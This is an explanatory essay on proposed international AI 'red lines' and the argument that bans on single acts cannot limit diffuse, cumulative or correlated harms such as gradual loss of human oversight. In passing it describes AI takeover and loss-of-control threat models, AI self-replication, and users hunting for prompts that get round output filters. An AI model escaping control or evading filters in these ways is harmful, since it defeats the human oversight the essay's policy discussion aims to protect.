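# Diffuse and cumulative AI risks that bright-line prohibitions do not capture

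## What AI red lines are, and how harm can build up from permitted steps

An artificial intelligence (AI) red line is an agreed prohibition, without exceptions, on a specific use, behaviour or capability of AI. Since September 2025, scientists, former heads of state and civil-society groups have campaigned for governments to adopt a list of such prohibitions, as earlier governments did for biological and chemical weapons. Many of the dangers they cite would be distinct events, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen or operators losing the ability to switch off a system.

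Other feared harms would build up from many separate decisions rather than a single event. Firms, ministries and private users hand tasks to AI one at a time, lawfully and usually for good reasons. Together, these decisions may leave people with less say over the economy and the state, or leave a whole industry exposed to one fault in a shared model. Researchers and lawyers disagree about whether an agreement made up of bans can do anything about such harms, and whether a treaty that omits them would in effect approve them.

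### What a red line prohibits

The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Red lines differ from most regulation because they apply regardless of the benefits. A regulator deciding whether to license a medicine, for example, weighs its benefits against its risks.

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules from standards. An official can decide whether someone has broken a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from a few stated facts, without looking into the circumstances. A standard states a goal or quality, such as "drive with reasonable care", and courts or regulators work out what it requires case by case. Advocates of red lines generally want them to be bright-line rules. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, a group that included the computer scientist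 Stuart Russell asked for prohibitions that are well defined, measurable, limited to obviously unacceptable conduct, and applied uniformly everywhere. The group conceded that some of its candidate red lines do not meet these criteria. For instance, whether a chatbot has given advice on building a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on what the user intends and already knows.

"Power-seeking" by an AI system is even harder to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, asks whether it would include giving a persuasive answer or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task. The essay tentatively defines it as any action that gives the system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Deciding what counts as "substantially" requires the kind of judgement that a bright line is supposed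 to remove.

Red lines also differ in what they forbid:

- A ban on a use binds people. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit anyone from delegating the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system.
- A ban on a behaviour concerns what a system does, whether or not a person asked for it. The Forum's group suggested that AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves.
- A ban on a capability takes effect earlier, because a developer breaks it by building a system that could do the forbidden thing, even if the system never does it. The Global Call's example on self-replication has this form: it would prohibit the development of systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation.

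The campaign classes that last example as a behaviour, but the distinction between uses and behaviours matters for enforcement. The World Economic Forum group expected governments to police uses mostly by penalising violations after the fact, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviours, the OECD.AI essay would require developers to prove before release that a system will not cross the red line. It adds that developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, probably could not prove this.

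Some red lines already exist. The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses, including public social scoring and subliminal manipulation. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. All 193 UNESCO member states have adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Companies have also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's framework requires staff to halt further development of a model with critical cyber-offence capability until they have specified adequate safeguards. The Global Call treats these as groundwork for an agreement between states.

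An inspector would normally check compliance with any kind of treaty ban one case at a time. A per-act limit applies to a single system, model or action. An aggregate cap limits the total amount of an activity across everyone who takes part in it. Either can be set in terms of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model, which regulators often take as a proxy for what the model can do. A ceiling on each model's training compute is a per-act limit, and it allows any number of models just below it. A ceiling on the total training compute that all developers use in a year would be an aggregate cap.

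### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025, at a high-level meeting for the United Nations' 80th anniversary. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. In their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a few senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

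The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The Global Call gives examples but leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats, so the signatories did not endorse a particular list. The organisers described two acceptable outcomes by the deadline, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations or a joint ministerial statement that opens negotiations for a binding treaty. They did not expect a finished treaty by then. They think any eventual treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance, and an independent body to oversee it.

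After the launch the campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months. One took place at the Athens Roundtable, which despite its name met in London; The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) puts attendance at the whole event at over 140. According to the Global Call, participants at every workshop arrived independently at the same six risk domains:

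- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons ("CBRN uplift")
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Because one campaign convened all six meetings, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same result from unconnected groups would be. It does have some outside support. In *Extreme risks from AI*, the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, cites independent expert assessments that single out four main concerns: cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. All four are on the campaign's list. The opening statement that the signatories endorsed is broader than either list, and also warns of mass unemployment, which none of the campaign's example bans covers.

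In early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on a set of red lines. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, had called for international red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect were still urging governments to open negotiations. They emphasized one threshold, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself), in their joint statement, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). Governments also signed declarations on control of frontier models in September and on AI safety and security in November. On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, almost eleven months past the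 campaign's deadline, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the start of December, ministers from EU countries proposed a global agreement to control the development of AI, as the Belarusian news site Charter 97 reported in *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026), citing Politico.

### Diffuse, cumulative and correlated harm

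City traffic shows how harm can build up from permitted conduct. Even if every car has passed its emissions test and every driver holds a licence, the air can still make people ill. This harm is diffuse because it has many causes and many victims, and no single driver is responsible for most of it. It is also cumulative, because each trip adds an amount of pollution that is too small to matter by itself. The emissions test limits what a car gives off per kilometre, but not how many cars there are or how far people drive them.

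If a third of those cars left the factory with the same defective exhaust filter, they would all begin to pollute more in the same way and at roughly the same age. This is a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once, or in the same way, because they have something in common. With AI systems, the shared element is usually a model, a body of data or a supplier.

AI could cause diffuse harm through hiring. If ten thousand firms each take on one fewer trainee because an AI system does the work instead, ten thousand people are left without a first job. No firm has broken a rule, and none could have changed the overall outcome by acting differently. There is no obvious act to prohibit, unless a government is prepared to ban the use of AI for junior work altogether.

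Cumulative harm can also build up in one person. A single friendly conversation with a chatbot may not harm a child, but a year of daily conversations may leave the child dependent on it. The Global Call proposes banning, among other things, AI that generates sexual abuse material and AI that facilitates hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. For child-facing systems in general, it instead calls for a children's rights assessment before release and continuous monitoring afterwards, on the ground that harms in this setting "are cumulative and may not be immediately visible".

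Correlated failure could occur if most banks in a country bought credit scores from vendors that all built on the same AI model, and that model underrated people with unusual work histories. If the banks' errors were independent, an applicant wrongly refused by one bank could try another, but banks that shared the model would all refuse the same applicant. An audit of any one bank would find an ordinary error rate and miss that the banks' errors fall on the same people.

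Gradual disempowerment, the largest harm under discussion, combines several of these features. It is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation step by step. Many actors would contribute to it, and it would build up over years. No step would have to involve a malfunctioning system or a person who means harm.

### How classifications of AI risk made room for such harms

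Discussions of AI risk long divided it into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe criticised this division for directing attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the system that behaved in an unintended way or the person who abused it. They added structure as a third category. A structural risk comes from the way a technology changes incentives and institutions, so engineers and users alone cannot remedy it. In one of their examples, if AI made it easier to locate an opponent's hidden nuclear missiles, both sides would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even though every system worked as designed and nobody had misused one.

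The current reference point is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond roughly to the older categories of misuse and accident. Systemic risks resemble structural risks, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined structural risk by its cause, a change in incentives, while the report's two chapters on systemic risks are named after what may be harmed, labour markets and human autonomy. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. It makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open whether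 bans are the right response to any of its categories.

The campaign's six domains match only some of the chapters. Cyberattacks, manipulation, and help with biological and chemical weapons each have a chapter under malicious use, and loss of control has one under malfunctions. No domain corresponds to the chapter on labour markets, and children's safety is at most a partial match for the chapter on human autonomy. Correlated failure has neither a domain of its own nor a chapter.

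People who write about AI governance answer this mismatch in four ways. Critics of red lines argue that a ban applies to one act at a time, so no number of bans in a treaty can limit a total. Supporters reply that red lines are a minimum, and that other rules can and should cover the rest. A third answer, mainly from law, is that states can write obligations as broad standards or aggregate caps, or use the doctrine of the composite act, under which a series of actions or omissions can be wrongful when taken together. Others hold that each country should deal with diffuse harms through its own policies, not through treaties.

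## The case that bans on single systems cannot limit a total

The critics' argument that bans cannot limit a total has four premises:

1. A per-act limit leaves the number of acts open. If each of N actors may do up to an amount t, the total can reach N × t, and the rule does not restrict N.
2. Some harms begin only once a total passes a threshold. No step towards the threshold is worse than the others, so no line on a single step can be well placed.
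3. Harms interact, and together they can do more damage than they would separately.
4. People come to treat whatever a treaty does not ban as accepted.

If the first three claims hold, bans are not enough. To show that a treaty of bans would make cumulative harms worse, critics also need the fourth.

### A rule that nobody breaks

Suppose that people review every decision that a country's ministries, banks and hospitals make, and a treaty bans any AI deployment that removes 5% or more of the decisions still under human review. Over several years, organisations make 1,000 deployments. Each removes 0.1% of the decisions still under review, a fiftieth of the treaty's threshold. The share that people still review is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%. People have stopped reviewing the other 63%, although no deployment broke the ban.

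A stricter limit does not solve the problem. If the treaty banned anything above 0.05%, 2,000 deployments of that size would leave the same 37%. Under the original limit, organisations could get there much faster, because twenty deployments of just under 5% each would leave about 36%. The ban restricts how much can change in one step, which may give people time to notice and object, but it sets no minimum for how much human review remains.

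The example assumes that nobody returns a decision to human review and that all the deployments draw on the same pool. A country whose officials reversed bad deployments would keep more human review than the example shows. The calculation shows what the rule permits and is not a forecast.

"Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), describes a similar problem with small risks. Suppose nuclear engineers ignored any chance of catastrophe of one in a million or less. Each component of a reactor could then carry a one-in-a-million chance of causing one on any given day. If there were 100 reactors with 1,000 such components each, the engineers would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Parfit advised counting each tiny chance at its true size whenever the stakes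 are very high or people will take the chance very many times.

A limit can also give firms a reason to increase N. Hugo Roger Paz's white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (December 2025) describes a regulator that wants to prevent discrimination in hiring and credit scoring. The regulator classes the AI systems that make these decisions as high-risk and requires bias audits and human oversight. Firms respond by splitting each system into a model that filters applications, another that recommends, a person who signs off, and a later review. Each part falls below the regulator's threshold. Auditors check the parts one at a time and miss discrimination that arises from how the parts interact. The person who signs off relies on what the filter lets through.

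Paz presents this as an illustration of a recurring pattern but documents no actual case. Paz is also criticising risk-based regulation in general, and outright bans are only one tier of it. Still, the incentive is easy to see, and it could well be stronger for a ban than for an audit requirement, since a firm that breaks a ban loses the whole product. Paz attributes the failure to regulators' assumptions that they can list harms in advance, that causes stay stable, and that firms will not reorganise around the rules. On this view, better risk categories would not help, because firms would adapt to those too. Paz recommends that regulators treat each rule as provisional, test it in simulations before adopting it, and then measure what happens across the whole chain of decisions.

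### The same problem before AI

Economists and philosophers studied totals of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the Cornell economist Alfred E. Kahn (1966) described the loss of a railway line, a story that Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. In the 1950s the passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people often went by car, bus or plane. The railway could not cover its costs and closed the line in May 1959, to the dismay of the commuters.

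The town's residents had chosen how to make particular trips, but none had chosen to live in a town without a train. Only the railway had faced the larger question of whether to keep a service at all. In Kahn's general version, a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with an outcome X that equals 100x. Those same consumers might have voted against X if anyone had asked them. Kahn thought consumers can lose out because they make only narrow choices and never get to decide the larger question.

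The organisations in the worked example are in the commuters' position. Each decides on one deployment, and nobody decides that people should review only 37% of decisions. Kahn claims only that the sum of small choices may differ from what people would choose directly. He leaves open how often it does, and some people might be content with the 37%.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined "accumulative harm" in *Harm to Others* (1984). Kernohan's *Rights against Polluters* restates it as harm to someone that many people's actions bring about together, when no single person's action would be enough to cause it. Kernohan adds that several leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from public harms of this kind, such as air pollution from traffic. A victim of pollution from a million drivers cannot say whose conduct violated the right, as a victim of a single polluter could,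 so Kernohan would have pollution law aim at preventing harm to people's interests instead of protecting their rights. A prohibition that depends on finding one actor who has wronged one victim has the same problem.

Parfit went further and asked whether people who each do almost nothing can still do wrong. In his Bad Old Days case, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end of the day the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit called them the Harmless Torturers, and thought it absurd to conclude that they do nothing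 wrong.

A rule could forbid anyone to make another person's pain noticeably worse. An inspector who added up what each torturer does in a day would find that all of them broke the rule under the old method and none did under the new one, even though both methods involve a million turns of the switch.

Parfit concluded that people should ask whether an act is "one of a set of acts that will together harm other people". In Parfit's account, ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who does serious harm leaves a victim with an obvious complaint, and works badly when one person's conduct has tiny effects on millions. Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, cited the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal as real cases. The accidents killed some people and made others ill, and many more suffered effects that were supposedly painless and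 imperceptible but still slightly harmful.

### Why no single step stands out

The premise about thresholds adds a problem to the arithmetic of N × t, because a rule that depends only on the features of a deployment cannot identify the one that crosses the threshold. Suppose that in the worked example no harm occurs until people review fewer than 40% of decisions, when serious errors start to go uncorrected. The 916th deployment takes the share below 40%, but it removes 0.1% of the remaining decisions, like all the others. If the organisations had acted in a different order, another deployment would have been the 916th.

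Not every cumulative harm has this shape, and Parfit later separated the possibilities in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft that also withdrew part of the earlier argument. *Reasons and Persons* had claimed that some wrongs can only be explained by what a group does together. By 1988 Parfit thought that the effects of single acts were always enough, so long as people count small effects on large numbers. The draft distinguishes these patterns:

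- **Additive effects.** Each act has the same effect however many others people perform. If a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, every pint gives every man a little more.
- **Thresholds.** Beyond some number, a further act makes no difference. Once the cart is full, another pint only overflows. Voting is the classic case.
- **Effects that vary with the number of acts.** Each further act may, for example, do a little less than the one before.

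The critics' premise does not hold where harm is additive, because every step adds to the damage. A regulator therefore has good reason to restrict or charge for all of them. A ban on only the large steps would still miss most of the total if most of the steps were small.

If a series of steps causes a disaster by crossing a threshold, some step must take the total over it, so critics who say that no step matters overstate their case. When nobody knows where the threshold lies, each step has some chance of being the one that crosses it. If one of 1,000 deployments will cross it and each is equally likely to do so, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the whole harm. Parfit made a similar calculation about voting. A vote in a large, closely contested American state might have had one chance in a hundred million of deciding a presidential election, but the result would affect 200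 million Americans, so the expected benefit could still outweigh the trouble of voting. The critics need only the weaker claim that nobody can tell in advance which step will cross the threshold. That is enough to defeat a ban that is supposed to pick out the dangerous steps, though it is compatible with a small fee on every step.

Thresholds also deprive regulators of warnings. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives the example of banks in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not lead governments to tighten the rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. Some writers on AI hope that a serious accident will persuade the public to support a ban.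 Vredenburgh thinks this is less plausible for cumulative risks, because a weakening system may produce no serious accident until it is too late.

The precautionary principle does not settle the matter either. Roughly, it requires decision-makers to avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm, but it does not specify whether to apply this test to one decision or to many. Vredenburgh, following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, argues that this choice can reverse the result. A minister who considers one AI deployment sees a large benefit and a tiny risk and will probably have to approve it, but may have to refuse when considering all deployments together. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about which view politicians will take, given their record on climate change.

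The same reasoning applies to the sudden disasters that red lines are meant to prevent. Each decision to build a slightly more advanced system adds a little to the probability of extinction, but no single decision adds enough to trigger precaution. So a ban on a capability may also require drawing a line on a gradual scale, which raises the same doubts about where to draw it.

### How harms might combine

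Researchers have developed the premise about interaction mainly to explain how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Older accounts described a single event. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, reserved the word "catastrophe" for one decisive moment, not several events that only add up to something terrible. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis. The event typically involves a superintelligent system that pursues its own goal, gains access to computers, factories and power grids, and meets no effective resistance.

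Kasirzadeh sets against it an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes a collapse. The causal steps are as follows:

1. Different AI systems cause local disturbances, for instance in labour markets, public debate or the security of household devices.
2. These spread through particular connections between parts of society, such as the economy, politics and the military. No single system reaches everything.
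3. Disturbances from different sources meet and amplify one another. A government that expands surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then answers with more surveillance.
4. Institutions lose their ability to correct problems, so each new disturbance is more likely to make the others worse.
5. A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed causes a collapse from which there is no recovery.

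The paper illustrates these steps with a story set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with fabricated material, surveillance is routine, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots follow. Governments distrust each other too much to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

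It is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh answers two objections to it. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites COVID-19 as an example of how quickly a local crisis can spread. The pandemic is weaker evidence of irreversible collapse, though, since societies came through it. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh responds by calling for better monitoring, and suggests simulations to test the hypothesis. But Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and anyone setting a legal limit on the total would need to know roughly where they are.

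Kasirzadeh does not reject bans. For decisive risks, the paper recommends central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, it recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. The two approaches are meant to work together.

Adam Bales (2025) makes a similar argument in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*. Bales claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, and that their interaction will make the total much worse than the sum of the harms in isolation. Bales also claims that the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The model assumes that power stays divided among many governments and companies, that people can keep up with the pace of change,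 and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. It therefore does not depend on an early takeover by a rogue superintelligence.

Bales supports the claim about interaction mainly by arguing that some harms reduce a society's capacity to deal with the rest. Rising inequality could provoke unrest and weaken the state. Responding to frequent attacks could exhaust institutions, much as COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity at its peak. Wealthy people who can pay for private hospitals and gated communities would have less reason to fix public problems, and disinformation would make it harder to agree on what the problems are. Bales then describes ways this could end in catastrophe, including extreme concentration of power and a loss of control similar to what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

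When harms make each other worse, separate limits on each can allow a total larger than the sum of the limits. Suppose two harms of sizes a and b produce a total of a + b + 0.1ab. If a treaty limits each harm to 10, its drafters might expect a total of no more than 20, but the total could reach 30. Even a cap on the aggregate amount of each harm would be too loose if the people who set it had considered that harm alone.

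But the same formula strengthens the case for bans. If a ban eliminates the second harm, the total falls from 30 to 10, a reduction of twice that harm's own size. Bales's list of interacting harms includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are also among the Global Call's domains. The final shock in Kasirzadeh's story is a cyberattack, which a well-enforced red line might have prevented, although a weakened society could presumably have collapsed after some other shock. Bales also concedes that harms can reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other damage. Bales sets such cases aside because the aim is to show how things could go badly wrong, and claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. Bales therefore does not settle whether interactions will make things worse on balance.

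### When the argument fails

The premise about numbers does not hold for the many red lines that forbid an act altogether. For these, t is zero, so N × t is zero for any N. If every state obeyed a ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, there would be no such delegations, no matter how many states had nuclear weapons. The critics' argument applies to bans that start above some positive amount, such as a compute ceiling for each model or a prohibition on "substantially greater" capability. It also applies to harms that arise entirely from conduct outside the bans, as most of the diffuse harms under discussion would.

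**If N is bounded**, the claim that the total has no limit is false. Suppose the regulator in the worked example issued only ten licences, each for one deployment that removes less than 5% of the decisions still under human review. At least 0.95^10, or about 60%, of decisions would remain under review. Cost can also limit N, since few companies can afford to train the largest models. But many thousands of organisations can use such a model once it exists, so a small N for training does not imply a small N for deployment. The regulator must also decide what counts as one deployment, or firms will divide their systems as Paz describes.

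If a ban covers a practice rather than an act, the number of actors no longer matters. For example, a law could forbid anyone to refuse welfare benefits without human review. No deployment could then lawfully remove any of those refusals from review, so there would be no series of small permitted steps towards a threshold. A legislator would deal with the Harmless Torturers in the same way, by forbidding anyone to turn the switch at all. Such a ban also stops steps that would have done no harm and perhaps some good, and it depends on a workable definition of the practice. If an official who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour counts as reviewing them, the ban may stay in force without preserving meaningful human review.

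A ban on one organisation's whole course of conduct would stop a single ministry from making fifty small deployments that together remove 5% of decisions, but it would not stop fifty ministries from making one each.

**If the rule limits the total**, the premise about numbers no longer applies. The premise about thresholds may still be true, but it is no longer an objection. A requirement that people review at least 40% of decisions would permit 915 deployments of the size in the example and stop the 916th. The regulator doesn't have to claim that the 916th is worse than the others, which it isn't, but does need a way to decide which organisations may go ahead, such as selling permits.

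Total harm may be easier to measure than each system's share of it. Robert Cooter and Ariel Porat note in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (2005) that an environmental agency can often measure the total harm from pollution much more easily than each polluter's contribution. It is much less clear whether anyone could measure human influence or the quality of oversight in the same way. Harms can also interact, so a cap on one total may be too loose if other harms are growing at the same time.

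None of these changes affects the premise that people treat what is not banned as accepted. That premise is an empirical claim about how officials, companies and the public respond to a treaty, so arithmetic about totals cannot support it. Paz offers a possible mechanism. In the story about hiring and credit, compliance is high, the paperwork is complete, and the regulator concludes that the rules work while discrimination continues. To show that this happens with bans, critics would need separate evidence, for example that scrutiny of some conduct fell, or that the conduct spread faster, after an agreement left it out. Without it, their argument supports adding other rules to a treaty of bans but gives no reason to oppose the treaty.

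## The case that red lines are a minimum and not a whole regime

Supporters of red lines do not claim that bans can deal with every AI risk. The OECD.AI essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* calls them a minimum baseline and "not a complete solution". The World Economic Forum group offered its list as a starting point that leaves out many kinds of undesirable behaviour. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* describes red lines as one of three areas of work, alongside a cross-border system for handling AI incidents and help for governments writing national rules.

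To answer the critics, supporters of red lines need to show that governments should start with bans and that doing so would not leave the slower harms unaddressed.

### Why supporters would start with irreversible harms

A government can still respond to rising unemployment by changing its taxes or labour laws, but nobody can recall an engineered pathogen once it has spread. The Global Call for AI Red Lines therefore gives priority to the most severe and potentially irreversible harms. The OECD.AI essay adds that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that ends in a permanent loss of human control, presumably because nobody could then impose them.

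Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) gives a different reason. It distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough. The advocacy group reserves red lines for the second kind, such as biometric mass surveillance. On this view, a treaty may leave out a serious harm because other measures can reduce it.

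Bans are also easier to write than a definition of safety. According to China Daily (2025), Stuart Russell told reporters in January 2025 that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what "safe" means, but that people can list some things they definitely do not want systems to do.

Critics can reply that slow harms may be irreversible too. Kasirzadeh's story describes a collapse with no recovery, and Vredenburgh expects cumulative risks to give less warning than sudden ones. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, one of the campaign's organisers, sees the same worry as a reason for red lines. In *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* (2025), Segerie expects neither a sharp transition between current systems and superintelligence nor a large accident that alerts everyone. Segerie argues that people might pass the point of no return without noticing, so governments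 should draw lines well before it.

Any such line will be somewhat arbitrary. Segerie accepts this and points to aviation and nuclear power, where regulators chose a maximum probability of catastrophe. They could have set it ten times higher or lower, but a fixed number obliges people to act when they reach it. The agenda also warns against drawing lines too early. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, yet a ban on models at the level of GPT-3 would probably have been a mistake. Segerie would therefore let technical bodies update the details of a ban as the science changes.

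A numerical limit answers the critics when the gradual change happens within one developer's systems, because an inspector can test each new system against it. It does not help when the change comes from many small deployments by different organisations, because no single system comes close to the limit.

### What rival states might accept

The Global Call describes red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, since even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. Segerie cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both joined during the Cold War. After the UN Security Council discussed AI in September 2025, Segerie reported that almost all its members favoured regulating AI or setting red lines. But most of the statements Segerie quotes concern weapons. China and France opposed weapons that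 operate without human control. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although President Trump had offered to build an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons.

Negotiations take up diplomats' and ministers' time. Su Cizem, an analyst at The Future Society, acknowledged in Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem* that governments are being asked to prevent future unacceptable risks when they cannot agree about unacceptable things already happening. A critic could infer that negotiating bans takes time away from addressing other harms.

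Cizem's account also suggests a reply. Cizem first imagined one treaty, like those on atomic weapons, but now expects separate groups of specialists to work on each category of risk. Experts on biological weapons would not otherwise be writing labour policy, so the two efforts hardly compete for experts. They do compete for the attention of heads of government, whose support the campaign needs for a binding treaty. Participants at the Athens Roundtable proposed a route that would need less of that attention. According to The Future Society's report, they broadly preferred to build red lines into public procurement, sector regulation and model laws that countries can adapt, rather than wait for an ambitious treaty.

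### What a duty of proof would change

Supporters expect red lines to change how developers build systems in general. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from IDAIS, a series of dialogues between AI scientists, would make developers show that their systems will not cross the lines. They could use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The World Economic Forum group suggests that regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

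The group wanted compliance to be difficult. A ban that developers could satisfy by filtering certain outputs would leave the underlying system unchanged. A filter would not meet the standard in the OECD.AI essay, because people deliberately search for prompts that get round filters. The developer would have to show that the system behaves acceptably for essentially all inputs, or else redesign it, even if it had never come near the forbidden behaviour. The essay's model is nuclear power, where operators must prove an extremely low probability of failure before they start a reactor. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million per year.

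If this worked, the benefits would extend to uses that no treaty mentions. A company that understood its model well enough to prove that the model never copies itself would probably also be better at predicting how the model treats a lonely teenager or a loan applicant. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on AI systems under a duty to provide such proof.

A safety case still covers one system at a time, while tiny risks add up across many systems, as in Parfit's reactor example. A regulator could allow for that by setting a stricter limit for each system, but harms that arise while every system works properly are harder to deal with. A duty of proof could speed up the decline of human review, because ministries and banks would have more reason to hand decisions to a system with a proven safety record. The OECD.AI essay lists the public trust needed for AI adoption as a benefit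 of red lines.

But strict enforcement could slow the harms that come from using large language models, at least for a while. Developers of these models probably could not meet the standard today, so enforcement would keep many of their systems off the market. That would also make the bans much more costly and harder for governments to accept.

### Whether the same inspectors could watch slower harms

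The Global Call proposes an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check compliance. National regulators would license advanced systems and order safety audits. Global Partners Digital also asks governments to invest in monitoring. Supporters hope such institutions would notice harms that nobody had thought to ban.

The Athens Roundtable report explains how this could work by connecting red lines with AI incidents, which its organisers covered in separate sessions. Incident reports would show which risks had materialised and whether a system was approaching a line. Governments could then tighten an existing ban or write a new one. Cizem supports collecting such reports because any proposed line has probably "been crossed somewhere already", which governments would not know without monitoring.

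For children's safety, the participants went further and wanted regulators to treat child-facing AI as strictly as medicines, with independent audits before release. They also wanted monitoring to continue after release, because harm builds up through interaction and models can change in use. Monitoring would include tracking how systems perform in practice, automated incident reports and periodic "health checks" by outside examiners. The Global Call also includes continuous monitoring in its child-safety example, on similar grounds. A regulator with these powers could compare children after a week and after a year of using a chatbot, which no test before release can do.

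Outside such settings, a system based on incidents has a gap, because someone has to notice an event before anyone can report it. If thousands of firms each hire one trainee fewer, there is no single event to notice. Some Athens participants raised a related problem, that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before regulators act could mean that nobody ever addresses systemic harms.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, gives some idea of how a treaty body might develop. The Global Call notes that in March 2026 the OPCW reported on ways people could misuse AI in connection with such weapons. An inspectorate can therefore take up a technology that its founders did not foresee, but in this case it stayed within the subject of its treaty. An AI inspectorate would need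 a mandate to watch for a loss of human oversight. It would also need data that it could not get by examining models in a laboratory, such as how often officials overturn a machine's recommendation.

### Bans defined by scale

Some bans already depend on the scale of an activity. The European examples in Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* include a ban on the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Saving one photograph would not break that rule. The Global Call would prohibit mass surveillance, which likewise depends on how many people an operator watches.

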